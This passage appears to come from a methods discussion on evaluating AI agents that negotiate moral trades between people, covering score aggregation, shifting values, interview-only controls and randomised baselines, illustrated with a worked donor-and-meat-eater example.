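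Totals also make it harder to see what needs fixing. In *From Chats to Markets*, the best model scored 42.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines reaching a deal, the size of the joint gain and speed. Only the separate figures show that agents usually agreed and that much of the loss came from poor packages of terms. In a study of moral trade, researchers could set a minimum standard for each result in the table and compare approval rates only among methods that met every standard.

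### Changing values and uncertain baselines

Researchers can check whether both sides approve of a deal without measuring their values in a common unit, but comparing methods sometimes requires one. If Vera prefers the mediator's deal and Paul prefers the agents', there is no neutral scale for judging which method did better. Researchers can report how often both principals prefer the same method and how often they split. Adding up the principals' satisfaction ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because the sum assumes that a point on one person's scale is worth the same as a point on the other's.

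Values can also change during the study. Suppose Vera would donate at most 1 per cent before the negotiation, 2 per cent just after it and 1.2 per cent six months later. A deal at 1.5 per cent is acceptable by the values she held just after the negotiation, but not by her earlier or later ones. Her later view deserves some weight because she has had time to think, but she may just be tired of paying. The researchers should report all three judgments and ask her what changed her mind. They should wait more than two weeks before the first follow-up, since the persuasive chatbots that Lyu and colleagues tested had effects that lasted at least that long.

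An interview can change people's views even without a negotiation, because it may be the first time they have thought about the question. Some participants should therefore do only the interviews. If people with agents become more willing to accept the kinds of deal their agents proposed, and people who were only interviewed don't, the agents probably influenced them. Participants might still welcome that influence, so the researchers could show them their original answers and the best arguments against their new views, then ask whether they still agree with the change.

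The hardest thing to measure is what people would have done without the deal. To estimate this, the researchers could wait until both principals have approved a deal, then choose at random whether it takes effect. Comparing Paul with meat-eaters in general won't work, because people who accept such deals may already be thinking of giving up meat.

Suppose 90 per cent of the meat-eaters whose deals take effect give up meat, and so do 50 per cent of those whose deals don't. The deals then caused only 40 per cent of the first group to stop. With Vera's numbers and a 1 per cent donation, the average vegetarian loses 0.6 (0.4 × 6 − 3 = −0.6), even though both principals approved every deal and 90 per cent of the meat-eaters kept their promises. The researchers would have to make the same comparison for the donors.

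This method gives only an average, so it can't show whether a particular Paul would have changed his diet. People whose deals don't take effect may also behave differently because they know about the offer. Some might keep eating meat in the hope of being paid later, which would make the deals look more effective than they were. Others might take up meat before the study starts to qualify. The researchers should therefore record everyone's diet before mentioning payment.
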